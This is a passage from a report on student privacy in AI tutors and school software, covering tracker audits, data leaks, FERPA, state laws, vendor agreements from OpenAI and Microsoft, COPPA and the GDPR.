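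The claim in the press release's headline is doubtful. Atabey and colleagues found Intercom on MagicSchool, clicked on its entry in Ghostery to trace its connections, and found erotic and "friend finder" sites. They concluded that adult advertisers were tracking the child. But Intercom supplies support widgets to many unrelated businesses, so the connection may mean only that some adult sites use it too, which wouldn't give them any information about a pupil on MagicSchool. The finding that a 12-year-old's homework account loaded Google Ads is better supported and is troubling on its own.

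Ghostery shows which tracking companies a page contacts but gives little sign of what they receive. Atabey and colleagues acknowledge that its view of data practices is limited. Their audit is therefore evidence that trackers were present, but it doesn't establish that any of them received a child's conversation.

Some of the details may have changed, since MagicSchool's current privacy policy dates from 19 March 2026, after the last round of tests. MediaLaws' *(Un)fairness by design*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that none of the five tools fully met the UK's children's code, a set of data protection standards for online services. The researchers describe the follow-up as work in progress.

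### One hundred school apps in Utah

The largest of these studies began when the Utah State Board of Education worked with Brigham Young University and the nonprofit Internet Safety Labs to check whether school software companies were keeping the promises in their contracts. Keith and colleagues identified about 3,000 apps and websites in use across the state and chose 100 to test. The testers set up each one as a child under 13, used it for 15 to 20 minutes and recorded what data it sent and to whom.

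Utah's standard agreements list the kinds of student data a company may collect. Traffic from the 85 apps with such an agreement showed that 44 (52%) collected at least one kind that the agreement didn't allow, and that 11 shared such data with a third party. Overall, 61% of apps shared data with third parties and 36% with advertising companies. One app sent data to 54 advertising companies.

The apps shared unique user identifiers with advertising companies more often than any other type of data. These codes can be used to follow someone from one site to another. The main evidence on advertising is therefore about identifiers, not what pupils wrote. The published summary doesn't separate apps that use AI from those that don't. The apps it names include typing lessons, flashcards and the graphing calculator Desmos, so the percentages describe school software in general and may not hold for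 AI tutors.

Keith and colleagues gave the companies a chance to respond, which added ten months to the project. The state wrote to 50 companies about data that their agreements didn't list, and 31 signed or promised to sign a new agreement. This corrected the paperwork, but listing more data doesn't by itself reduce what a company collects. Another 13 explained the discrepancies, mostly by pointing out that the testers had used an ordinary commercial account instead of a school one. The researchers accepted those explanations and removed them from the results.

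The state also asked 28 companies about advertising traffic, and seven changed their websites or had already done so. Others said advertising appeared only in their free or consumer versions. That may be true, but Keith and colleagues doubted that every school was using the safer version. One company advertised its education version through a small link away from the centre of its website and displayed the commercial version much more prominently.

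Companies that responded adequately could have their names removed from the report. This probably encouraged them to cooperate, but it also prevents parents from looking up most of the apps that broke their agreements. Eight companies didn't respond.

In one test, an app shared data with nine third parties, eight of them connected with advertising. In a second test several months later, it shared nothing. The company may have turned the sharing off, or the app may send data only at certain times, such as when someone creates an account. A school that finds no sharing in a single test therefore can't be sure that the app never shares data.

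According to Malwarebytes' *Popular school apps may be sharing student data with advertisers* (2026), Utah has since passed a law requiring schools to end a contract if the company doesn't fix a confirmed privacy violation. The law took effect on 1 July 2026.

Utah's apps don't appear to be unusual nationally. Internet Safety Labs reviewed the traffic of 1,541 apps that American schools recommended or required, and found that 16% sent student data to registered data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. LeVasseur (2026) showed in slides for Vermont's legislature that 68% of 1,357 school apps sent traffic to Google and 33% to Facebook. Those tests date from 2022, before most schools had heard of AI tutors, so they are useful mainly as a baseline.

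### Leaks and breaches

The best-known recent leaks of AI conversations involved general chatbots and a toy rather than dedicated tutors, but several had simple causes that could affect a tutor just as easily.

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek open on the internet, with no password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it. Strangers could have read the chats before then, though Wiz's discovery doesn't show that any did.

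Sharing features caused two leaks that summer, with no hacking involved. In July, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had created links to share their chats and ticked a box that let search engines find them, though some probably didn't understand what it meant. OpenAI withdrew the option. In August, Forbes reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button had published them on open web pages without warning users that this could happen. A pupil who used one of these features to send a friend her revision notes could have made the whole conversation public.

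In early 2026, a researcher told 404 Media that a misconfigured database had exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI. This leak is the most relevant to small tutoring companies because the app, like many AI tutors, runs on models from larger companies, whose safeguards don't cover the app company's database.

Wired reported in January 2026 that anyone with a Google account could log in to a web portal for Bondu, an AI toy that talks with young children, and read about 50,000 transcripts of their conversations. After the researchers who found the flaw contacted the company, it took the portal down and fixed it.

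A supplier can also leak information about users without leaking what they typed. In November 2025 an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on the website for its business customers' API accounts. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said that the data contained no chats and that ordinary ChatGPT users were unaffected. The stolen data might have included developers who built tutors on OpenAI's models, but it would not have included the pupils using those tutors.

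## What schools can authorise under US law and contracts

An American school can usually share its pupils' data with a tutoring company without asking each family for permission. Federal law permits this as long as the school stays in control of the data. State law and the contract determine most of what the company may then do with it.

### FERPA and the school official exception

The main federal law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA). It binds schools and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education, which includes almost all public schools. According to guidance from the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, FERPA applies only where an educational institution uses personally identifiable information from an education record. An education record is one that the school, or a party acting for it, maintains and that directly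 relates to a student.

In written testimony to a House committee, Venzke describes the core of FERPA as a ban on disclosing this information without consent unless an exception applies. One exception lets schools share records with "school officials". The phrase suggests a head teacher or a counsellor, but the Department of Education's regulations extend it to outside companies on four conditions:

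1. The company does a job for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.

2. It meets the criteria in the school's annual notice to families for who counts as a school official with a legitimate educational interest.

3. The school directly controls how the company uses and maintains the records.

4. The company uses the records only for the purpose the school authorised, and doesn't pass them on without permission.

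A tutoring company easily meets the first condition, since tutoring is a teacher's job. The third is harder to meet because a school can't supervise a company's servers as it supervises a teacher, so in practice "direct control" usually means a contract. Clarke (2026) points out that a school can make a commercial AI platform a school official with a single contract clause, and the platform then handles student data with little further oversight. The tests in Utah support this criticism, because just over half of the apps with a privacy agreement collected data that the agreement didn't allow.

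FERPA also leaves companies fairly free to use de-identified data. Clarke considers its de-identification requirements minimal. Deleting names is not enough, though, because FERPA's definition of personally identifiable information includes indirect identifiers, as Student Privacy Compass' *2025 EdTech Guide* (2025) explains. But the company normally de-identifies the data itself, and a school has little means of checking the result.

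Families can't sue under FERPA, as the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002). The Department of Education enforces the law, mainly by threatening to withhold a school's federal funding. It can also bar a school from sharing records with a company for at least five years if the company unlawfully passed records on.

### When a chat log is an education record

Congress wrote FERPA for paper files, and the courts have said little about conversations with software. The closest Supreme Court case, *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), was about pupils marking each other's work. The Court decided that the papers weren't education records at that stage because the school wasn't yet maintaining them. The Court took "maintain" to suggest keeping records in a filing cabinet in a records room or in a permanent secure database. Venzke quotes this description as the traditional core of the definition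 of education records, but argues that it extends much further.

A conversation that a company stores for a school under a pupil's name would fit even the narrow description. Other cases are less clear, and the Department of Education's 2014 guidance on online services gives no single answer that covers them all. The table applies the definition to some common situations.

| Situation | Is the conversation an education record? |
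|---|---|
| A pupil uses a school-licensed tutor that stores chats under her name | Almost certainly, because the company maintains it for the school |
| The tutor and its suppliers store nothing after the session | Probably not, unless the school keeps a copy |
| The company keeps only properly de-identified text | No |
| A pupil uses her own consumer account for homework | No |
| She hands in a transcript of that chat with her essay | The school's copy probably is; the chatbot company's copy isn't |

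FERPA doesn't cover a pupil's own account, even if a teacher set the homework, because the company isn't acting for the school when it stores her chats. If the girl with the *Of Mice and Men* essay mentions her father's drinking in a school-licensed tutor, the school has to treat the conversation as her record, but it has no such duty if she types the same words into her own ChatGPT account. The case is less clear when a teacher tells a whole class to open consumer accounts, because the company is then doing the school's work without a contract that would make it a school official.

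Teachers can also take information out of FERPA's protection by accident. In July 2026, Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers, a free service for American school teachers, and described its data protections as aligned with FERPA. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, reports that Anthropic clarified in August that uploading student work without the district's approval might still break the law. A teacher who signs up alone is not covered by a contract between the district and Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* help page, a district can set up its own organisation in the service, and the terms the district accepts then govern teachers' use there.

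Counting a chat log as an education record disadvantages some pupils, because FERPA also gives parents access to their children's records. On 2 December 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that schools can't use FERPA to withhold information about a child's gender identity from parents who ask for it. Lumpkin (2026) notes in *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents* that the opinion isn't binding but indicates the position the department will take in court. Cole and Donley (2026) report in *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* that the Department of Education had issued similar guidance in March 2025 and has since opened several investigations. A pupil who asks a school chatbot about her gender may therefore be creating a record that her parents can request.

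### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

FERPA doesn't override stricter state laws, as Venzke notes, and many states have passed them. The table shows the main rules in three large states as of 2025. Legislatures amend these laws often, so districts should check the current text.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Student Online Personal Information Protection Act | Education Law section 2-d | Student Online Personal Protection Act |
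| Sale of student data | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Advertising | No targeted advertising | No marketing or other commercial use | No targeted advertising |
| Improving the company's own product | Allowed | Regulations treat it as a commercial use | Allowed |
| Written contract | Required by a separate law | Required | Required, and the school must publish it |
| Which companies | Those whose services target schools | Any contractor that receives student data from a school | Those whose services target schools |

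The last row matters most for general chatbots. California and Illinois exempt services for a general audience, so the consumer version of ChatGPT is probably outside both laws, even if every pupil in a class uses it. Whether New York's law applies depends on the contract, so it covers a general chatbot that a school buys but not an account that a pupil opens herself.

All three laws are older than ChatGPT, and none was written to regulate the training of language models. A company in California or Illinois might interpret its right to improve its service as permission to train its tutor on identifiable chats. That argument is much harder to make in New York, where the regulations treat using student data to develop or improve products as a forbidden commercial purpose. Of the three states, Illinois makes it easiest for parents to find out what a school agreed to, because they can read the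 contract on the school's website.

### OpenAI's student data agreement

OpenAI's Student Data Privacy Agreement is a standard four-page document added to a school's contract for ChatGPT Edu or ChatGPT for Teachers. Much of it turns the conditions above into contractual duties.

| Clause | What it provides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI acts as a school official under the school's direct control | None stated |
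| 2.1 | The school owns student data and every copy of it | None stated |
| 2.2 | OpenAI answers the school's requests to view or correct data within 45 days, or sooner if state law requires | Parents must go through the school |
| 2.3 | A student's work can move to an account of her own | OpenAI needn't delete it when the contract ends |
| 2.4 | OpenAI tells the school before giving data to a government body | Not if the law, or a lawful instruction from that body, forbids it |
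| 2.5 | Subprocessors must protect the data at least as strictly | None stated |
| 3 | The school gives notices, obtains consents and sets up accounts | No minor may use the service without a parent's consent |
| 4.2 | OpenAI uses the data only to provide the service | Also allows uses that privacy law or the main contract permits |
| 4.3 | OpenAI won't sell the data, and shares it only as the school or the agreement allows | De-identified data, legal demands and subprocessors |
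| 4.4 | OpenAI won't try to re-identify de-identified data | It can use that data for any purpose privacy law allows |
| 4.5 | OpenAI disposes of the data when the contract ends | No deadline; de-identified data stays |
| 4.6 | No targeted advertising or unrelated profiles | OpenAI may recommend products to teachers |
| 5 | OpenAI reports security incidents "without undue delay" | No fixed number of hours |

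The student agreement doesn't mention training. A school that wants to keep its students' conversations out of future models has to rely on clause 4.2 and on OpenAI's separate promise not to train on these accounts by default. Clause 4.2 limits OpenAI to using student data to provide the service, but it also lets OpenAI use and disclose that data as the main services agreement permits, which weakens the limit. The student agreement prevails if the two conflict, but a permission it expressly includes may not count as a conflict.

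De-identified data is a larger gap because the agreement excludes it from the definition of student data. The school therefore doesn't own it, can't have it deleted and can't stop OpenAI from sharing it. FERPA also places few limits on it. The agreement does define de-identified data strictly, ruling out any information that could be linked to one person in combination with other details. An essay about a named village's only bakery wouldn't qualify just because software had removed the author's name.

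A breach of the database might also fall outside clause 5, because the agreement defines a security incident as a failure by OpenAI to follow its own security measures that leads to unauthorised access. If an attacker got in despite OpenAI following every measure, this agreement wouldn't clearly require OpenAI to tell the school, though state law might. OpenAI can also change the measures. If a change materially weakens them, the school has five business days from the change to end the contract, but nothing in this document requires OpenAI to announce the change.

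A graduate who transfers her essays to a personal account under clause 2.3 keeps her work, but consumer terms then apply to it instead of the school's contract. She may want to check the training setting first.

### The standard Microsoft signed

Microsoft has accepted stricter terms in the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), signed it on 7 September 2026 and announced it two days later. The Academy is a teacher-training centre that the union runs with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies help fund the body that holds them to the standard. Even so, Education Week (2026) reported in May that the companies were slow to accept the Academy's standards because they would have to change their products.

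The definitions are broad. Student data includes prompts, the model's replies, memory files, device identifiers and metadata, which together make up most of a conversation record. "Covered data" also includes data that teachers and administrators generate. Training includes any use of data to alter a model's "weights, parameters, or behaviors", so the ban would also cover using data to change how the tutor behaves without changing its parameters.

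Principle 1 then bans Microsoft from using covered data to train, fine-tune, benchmark or otherwise improve any AI model. The word "benchmark" matters because an ordinary promise not to train does not rule out testing a new model on pupils' old questions. The ban covers data from before the agreement and continues after the agreement ends. It also covers de-identified data and synthetic data that Microsoft generates from pupils' conversations. On request, a senior officer must confirm in writing each year that Microsoft has complied.

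The first of two exceptions is for safety and security. Microsoft may process covered data to detect threats such as self-harm, grooming or hacking, and to evaluate or improve a safety classifier. It must process as little data as it reasonably can and show that each use meets the conditions. It may keep this data for as long as the safety purpose reasonably requires, with no maximum period, so it could still hold a mistaken flag on a pupil's history essay after deleting the rest of her record.

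The second exception is for telemetry, meaning technical and operational data from which Microsoft has removed anything that could reasonably identify a student or teacher. Microsoft may use telemetry for "product improvements", though not to train generative models, build profiles or target advertising. The standard's ban on using covered data for product development doesn't apply, because telemetry doesn't count as covered data. Crash counts are clearly telemetry, but the de-identified text of a pupil's question probably isn't, because it is hardly technical or operational. However, the definition doesn't explicitly exclude text. Sparks also warns that de-identification can fail when several documents describe the same child. For example, a pupil might write an essay about a family row in Maine, and a teacher might ask for help with a letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after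 a holiday there.

### Deletion, audits and enforcement

Schools set their own retention periods under the standard. Once a school starts a deletion, Microsoft has 180 days to erase the data from active systems. A school that never starts one can keep a pupil's chats for years, even though the 180 days is labelled a maximum retention period elsewhere in the standard. Backups also have a 180-day limit, and the wording doesn't make clear whether the two periods overlap. If a school deleted its chats on 1 March 2027, Microsoft could take until 28 August to clear its active systems and, if the two periods run one after the other, until 24 February 2028 to clear the backups. Legal holds and the safety exception can extend these periods. Deletion from consumer ChatGPT normally takes up to 30 days.

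Other terms are more demanding. Microsoft must report an actual or suspected breach within 72 hours, even if it is still investigating. It must publish its subprocessors, and a school that objects to a new one can end its subscription without penalty. The standard also bans keystroke logging, long-term profiling and the collection of biometric data unless the school approves in writing. Microsoft obtained an exemption from these bans for Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help pupils practise speaking in public. Pupils must be able to view, erase or switch off a product's memory of them, though schools may first have to request these controls.

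The AFT told the Associated Press that the agreement requires third-party audits for compliance, but the section on audits requires general certifications, mostly in security and privacy management. None of them checks Microsoft against the ten principles. Microsoft doesn't yet have the certification for managing AI systems, ISO 42001, and aims to obtain it by the end of 2027. The annual statement on training is more relevant, but Microsoft writes it and only has to provide it on request. The one properly independent check covers fairness rather than privacy. Within a year, Microsoft must fund a peer-reviewed study of how well its products serve different groups of students, and it has no control over the findings.

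| Who | What they can do if Microsoft breaks the standard |
|---|---|
| A district that has added the terms to its contract | End the contract if Microsoft doesn't fix a material breach, and seek damages |
| A district that hasn't | Rely on its existing contract |
| The Academy and the union | Demand a fix, seek a court order, remove Microsoft from the standard and announce the removal |
| Parents and pupils | Complain to the school or Microsoft; the standard gives them no right to sue |

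Districts cannot enforce all ten protections in Microsoft's standard, although a fact sheet, Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, describes them all as contractually enforceable. Under the standard, only the Academy and the union can enforce the duties to publish plain-language guides and to fund the fairness study. Microsoft does appear to be publishing the guides. THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026) reported on a new guide to Microsoft's education products on 7 December, a day after the 90-day deadline for such materials.

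### Gaps in the standard

The standard covers only products that a company designs and markets mainly for education. It expressly excludes general-purpose software for productivity, communication, search and cloud computing, even if a school licenses it. Microsoft's Learning Zone, which the company is promoting to teachers, is probably covered. Microsoft's general Copilot assistant may not be, even when a pupil uses it through a school account to draft an essay in Word. The standard doesn't list the products it covers, so a district should ask Microsoft for a list before telling parents that their children's conversations are protected.

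The exclusion also affects tutors from other companies. Sparks mentions Khanmigo among the third-party vendors whose data the standard would protect. But Khan Academy names Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as a supplier for Khanmigo, and Azure is a general cloud service, so conversations that Khan Academy sends there are more likely to fall outside the standard. The standard applies only to educational institutions in the United States.

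Smith and the written agreement differ on whether districts have to opt in. Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, reports Smith's statement that the protections would take effect on 1 November for every district Microsoft works with, whether or not the district did anything. The agreement gives them to a school that has "opted in" and requires Microsoft to make them available on request. Microsoft's fact sheet is consistent with the agreement, stating that districts "can add" the protections to an existing contract without renegotiating it. Microsoft can apply the terms to every district and may have done so, but a district that might want to claim damages should add them to its own contract.

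Microsoft can leave the standard on 60 days' notice, and the agreement lasts only two years unless both sides renew it. The bans on training and on selling data are permanent, so they would still apply after Microsoft left. Terms that a district has already put into its contract survive if the union removes Microsoft from the standard. They probably also survive if Microsoft leaves voluntarily, because they are part of a separate agreement. The exit clause is a greater risk for districts that haven't yet opted in or whose contracts are about to end.

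The standard is inconsistent about how long Microsoft must keep reporting breaches after the agreement ends. Under Principle 9, the duty lasts as long as Microsoft or a subprocessor holds the data. Under Principle 10, it ends after two years or when Microsoft no longer holds any data, whichever comes first. If a backup from 2028 leaked in 2031, Microsoft could argue that it no longer had to tell the school.

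The standard lets Microsoft disclose covered data to "comply with the law" and does not require it to tell districts, before or after, when a government asks for student data. OpenAI's ordinary student agreement is better because clause 2.4 promises advance notice where the law allows it. The omission may matter less in practice, since the standard preserves any stronger protection in a district's existing contract, and Microsoft's general data protection addendum has long promised to notify customers of such demands unless the law prevents it. Still, the standard should have included a notice requirement, given its description of itself as "one of the highest standards".

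### Supporters, critics and later signatories

Weingarten called the agreement "iron-clad" in the AFT's announcement and described it as a response to federal and state inaction. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the union's New York City affiliate, argued that it gives districts more power over technology companies by letting them end contracts and seek damages. Mulgrew's claim is the stronger one, because a small district with no privacy lawyer could hardly have got Microsoft to agree to a ban on benchmarking and can now get one by asking. The claim about inaction doesn't account for laws in California, New York and Illinois that already forbid companies to sell student data or use it to target advertising. The standard mainly adds terms on AI training, which those laws cover vaguely or not at all.

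Fairplay, the online safety nonprofit, welcomed the deal with reservations. Its director, Josh Golin, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the safety provisions are meaningful but will be effective only if all AI companies sign, especially the largest. He also worried that schools will take good privacy terms as a reason to use a product. The agreement doesn't address whether AI belongs in classrooms or at what age children should start using it. Fairplay criticised Congress for failing to act, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026). Weingarten also wants legislation, so the two sides disagree more about how much a contract can achieve without a law than about privacy.

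Golin is right that the terms could give schools false confidence. A district might reasonably conclude from the standard that Microsoft won't train on its pupils' essays. But the district wouldn't learn whether the tutor improves those essays, and the privacy terms wouldn't protect a pupil who used her own account at home.

Anthropic signed in the autumn, and its agreement took effect on 10 November. Modan (2026) reports in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* that the terms apply to the company's existing agreements with school districts. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026), which draws on the union's announcement, describes the terms as applying automatically to districts that use Claude for Teachers. However, the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic contains the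 same opt-in wording and exclusion of general-purpose products as Microsoft's.

Anthropic's signature will change less for learners than Microsoft's, because Claude for Teachers is only for educators. It protects what teachers upload about their pupils, such as essays and reading assessments, but not pupils' own conversations with a chatbot. An 18-year-old pupil uses Claude under consumer terms. OpenAI said in September that it was discussing a pact with the union. Weingarten contacted Google before the announcement, hoping it would sign, but the company hadn't said whether it would.

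### The pauses in New York City and Los Angeles

At the start of the 2026–27 school year, the two largest school districts in the United States announced one-year limits on students' use of AI before reviewing their contracts. The Los Angeles limit extends through high school. The Associated Press reports that New York City's covers elementary and middle schools, but Sparks reports that it also includes most high schools. Mulgrew's comments to Gioino support the narrower version, since Mulgrew called AI inappropriate from kindergarten to eighth grade, when most pupils are 13 or 14.

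Privacy was only one reason for the pauses, which came with limits on screen time. Weingarten, who supports both measures, told K-12 Dive that the main reason for New York's pause was to return to developing children's ability to learn without having a machine think for them. Mulgrew wants teachers with AI training to examine the products before the city considers lifting its pause.

A pause stops new conversations on school accounts, but it doesn't delete the old ones. OpenAI's duty to dispose of student data begins when the contract ends, and Microsoft's 180-day period begins when a school starts a deletion. If either district suspends a tool without ending the contract or starting a deletion, last year's chats may remain on the company's servers throughout the pause. Pupils may also move to personal accounts at home, where neither FERPA nor the district's contracts apply.

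ABC News reports that the New York and Los Angeles districts also intend to review their AI tools and software contracts in detail for privacy, openness and accountability. Reading the contracts would show which tools lack a deletion deadline or allow companies to reuse de-identified conversations. It wouldn't show whether the companies comply, so the districts will also need to test the software, as Utah did.

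## Consent and data rights of learners and parents

School contracts mostly give rights to schools, but some privacy laws let learners and their parents see a conversation record, limit what a company does with it or have it erased. In the United States, these rights depend heavily on whether the child is under 13. European law gives them to learners of every age, but they are harder to use when a school has chosen the software.

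### COPPA and parental consent

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information online from a child under 13. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its rule under this law. The amended *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

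The COPPA Rule applies to commercial services aimed at children and to others that knowingly collect a child's information. The current text, in eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, exempts nonprofits outside the FTC's general authority. The rule therefore probably doesn't bind Khan Academy, which can still choose to follow it. It may also not apply to a general chatbot with a minimum age of 13 if the company doesn't know that a user has lied about her age.

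Names, photographs, voice recordings and device identifiers count as personal information. So does anything a company collects from a child about herself or her parents and combines with one of these identifiers. For example, a 10-year-old's remark to a tutor that her father drinks is personal information if the company stores it with her account.

A parent's consent must be verifiable, so a box marked "I am a parent" isn't enough. The company can ask for a signed form, a card payment or a video call, or compare the parent's face with an identity document. It can use a simpler method, such as an email with a follow-up confirmation, if it doesn't disclose the child's information to outsiders. Voice recordings are exempt only if the company uses them to answer the child's request, collects nothing else that identifies her and deletes them immediately, so a voice tutor with accounts and saved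 chats wouldn't qualify.

Parents can later review what the company holds about their child, tell it to delete that data and stop it from collecting more. The company may respond by ending the child's service, so a parent who wants one conversation deleted should first ask what will happen to the account. Parents can't sue under COPPA, which the FTC and state attorneys general enforce.

### AI training and retention under COPPA

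The amended COPPA rule requires a company to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosing the information to train or develop AI is not integral. A company also can't make a child's participation depend on the parent agreeing to a disclosure that isn't integral.

Suppose a commercial maths app for 10-year-olds sends each question to a model provider. If the provider uses the question only to produce the reply, it is supporting the app's internal operations, and the app doesn't need separate consent. If the provider also keeps the question to train its next model, it becomes a third party, and the parent must be able to refuse that use and still let the child use the app.

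The FTC's statement about AI training is in its explanation of the rule, not in the rule itself. A company could challenge that interpretation in court, but it would be unwise to assume that the FTC won't enforce it.

The protection is weaker when the company trains its own model, because it hasn't disclosed the child's information to anyone else. It must still tell parents how it intends to use the information and get their consent, but the rule doesn't require a separate choice about training, so a parent may have to accept training along with the tutoring. The rule also forbids companies to demand more information than a child reasonably needs to provide for an activity. But that only limits what the company collects, and the tutor may need the same question the company trains on to answer the child.

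The new retention limits are clearer. A company can keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes it was collected for, and never indefinitely. It must publish a written policy that gives those purposes, the business need for keeping the information and a timeframe for deleting it. The FTC refused requests from companies and trade groups to allow indefinite retention for purposes such as security and fraud prevention.

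The FTC had also proposed barring companies from keeping the information "for a secondary purpose", but it dropped those words after commenters asked whether they would rule out product improvement. A company may collect information for several purposes, including improving its service, if it discloses each one and gives a timeframe for deletion. The rule therefore bars a company from keeping a child's chats forever, but doesn't stop it from using them for product development in the meantime.

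It is less clear whether a company satisfies the rule by keeping data "while the account is active", as ClassDojo does with Dojo Tutor transcripts. The FTC's example is a specific period after the child last used the service or the subscription ended. A company that never closed unused accounts could keep a child's chats for years without setting a date for deleting them.

### When schools consent for parents

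Under the FTC's existing guidance, a school can consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the children's information only for the school's educational purposes and not for any other commercial purpose. This spares a teacher from collecting thirty forms before a class can use a maths tutor, but parents may not get a chance to refuse.

In January 2024 the FTC proposed writing this exception into the COPPA rule. The draft would have required a written agreement between the school and the company, and allowed the company to develop and improve the specific service the school had authorised. The FTC left these provisions out of the 2025 amendments because the Department of Education was planning changes to its FERPA regulations that might have conflicted with them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the FTC will consider those changes before deciding whether to revisit the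 exception.

The main unanswered question for AI tutors is whether improving the product counts as an educational purpose. A company might argue that it helps pupils by using their chats to correct its tutor's explanations. A parent could reply that the company is developing something it will sell to other schools. The abandoned draft would have settled much of this in the company's favour. Without it, a district is safer if its contract forbids this use of chats, as Microsoft's agreement with the teachers' union does.

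### American learners aged 13 to 17

COPPA stops protecting children when they turn 13, and no federal law gives teenagers equivalent rights. The FTC can still act if a company deceives them or treats them unfairly, but a 14-year-old can't use that power to make a company delete her chats.

Some states give teenagers more rights over their data. California lets residents of any age ask larger businesses to delete their personal information, and requires businesses to get permission before selling the data of anyone they know to be under 16. New York's Child Data Protection Act, which took effect in June 2025, covers everyone under 18. For users aged 13 to 17, companies generally need the teenager's informed consent unless the use is strictly necessary for a listed purpose, such as providing a service the teenager requested. The law should make it difficult for a company to train a general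 model on a New York teenager's essays by default if it knows the teenager's age or aims the service mainly at minors.

Congress is trying to close the federal gap. The Senate unanimously passed COPPA 2.0 on 5 March 2026 (Britt, 2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes the bill as extending COPPA's protections to minors under 17. The House has passed its own version as part of the KIDS Act. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), this version defines a child as under 14 and a teen as 14 to 17. It would ban targeted advertising to both groups and, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*, require data brokers that handle minors' information to register with the FTC.

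By August 2026 the House and Senate still hadn't agreed on children's online safety legislation. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, including measures on AI chatbots, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

*The Senate Should Reject KOSA's Privacy Risks* (Mullin, 2026) argues that these Senate proposals would expand age checks and so undermine everyone's privacy. This is a serious problem for general chatbots, because their providers can't treat 15-year-olds differently without first finding out which users are 15. A rule that covers only services aimed at minors would require fewer checks, but it wouldn't cover the chatbots that most learners use.

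### Federal Trade Commission cases

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Edmodo, a classroom platform, had collected information from children under 13 without valid consent and used some of it for advertising. Edmodo's terms made schools and teachers responsible for complying with COPPA, but Edmodo hadn't given them the information they needed to do so. Schools also couldn't consent on parents' behalf, because advertising wasn't an educational purpose.

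Until 2020, Edmodo also kept information indefinitely. By then it held data from about 36 million student accounts, of which only about a million were active. Edmodo had already closed its American service when it settled. The settlement included a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay.

The settlement also required Edmodo to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with children's information collected without proper consent. This requirement is the most relevant to AI tutors because a company that trained a tutor on unlawfully collected chats could lose the tutor as well as the chats. That is a much stronger deterrent than having to delete only the chats after training has finished.

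The FTC alleged that careless security practices at Chegg, a homework-help company, had exposed the data of about 40 million customers. In one breach, a former contractor used a login that gave full access to Chegg's cloud storage. The exposed data was unusually sensitive for a study company because Chegg's scholarship search service had collected details such as religion, sexual orientation and disabilities. The final order, from January 2023, required Chegg to limit what it collected and let customers see and delete their data. The order also helped older students because the FTC relied on its general consumer protection powers and not on COPPA.

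The most recent of these cases concerns Illuminate Education, which makes assessment and analytics software for schools. The FTC alleged that a hacker accessed the personal data of 10.1 million students, including health-related information. A supplier had warned Illuminate about many weaknesses almost two years earlier, but the company failed to fix them adequately. According to the FTC's complaint, the hacker used the login of an employee who had left three and a half years before. Illuminate also failed to tell schools about the breach as promptly as it had promised.

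The FTC finalised its order against Illuminate on 5 June 2026, according to GovTech. Illuminate must delete personal information it doesn't reasonably need to provide its products, publish a retention schedule and set up a proper security programme. It can't collect unnecessary information or mislead schools about how quickly it will report a breach. *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, notes that the FTC strengthened the limits on data collection and retention after EPIC criticised the first draft.

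The FTC order didn't impose a fine, although Illuminate had agreed to pay $5.1 million in a separate settlement with California, Connecticut and New York. None of these FTC cases involved an AI tutor, and the FTC brought all of them years after the conduct began. A family whose child's chats leak can't rely on the FTC to act soon enough to help.

### European rights and the weakness of consent at school

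The GDPR gives rights to people of every age. A parent usually exercises them for a young child, and a teenager who understands them can often exercise them herself.

A controller needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Consent is one, but a company can also rely on a contract with the user, a legal duty, a public task or its legitimate interests, among others. A tutoring company might rely on its contract to answer a learner's questions and on legitimate interests to improve its product. Health information and other sensitive data need an additional justification, such as explicit consent. A remark in a chat about dyslexia or a father's drinking problem would count as sensitive data.

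When an online service relies on consent, a child must be 16 to give it alone, although EU countries can set the age as low as 13, and Austria chose 14. Below the national age, a parent has to consent or authorise the child's consent. The age limit has no effect when the company relies on another legal basis, so a parent doesn't have to approve every use of a child's data.

Purpose limitation means a controller must collect data for specific purposes and not later use it in ways that are incompatible with them. A school that stores chats so pupils can return to their notes can't simply give those chats to a company to develop a commercial chatbot. The controller has to consider how closely the purposes are related, what people would expect, how the new use could affect them and how sensitive the data is. The rules are more lenient for scientific research, but only with safeguards.

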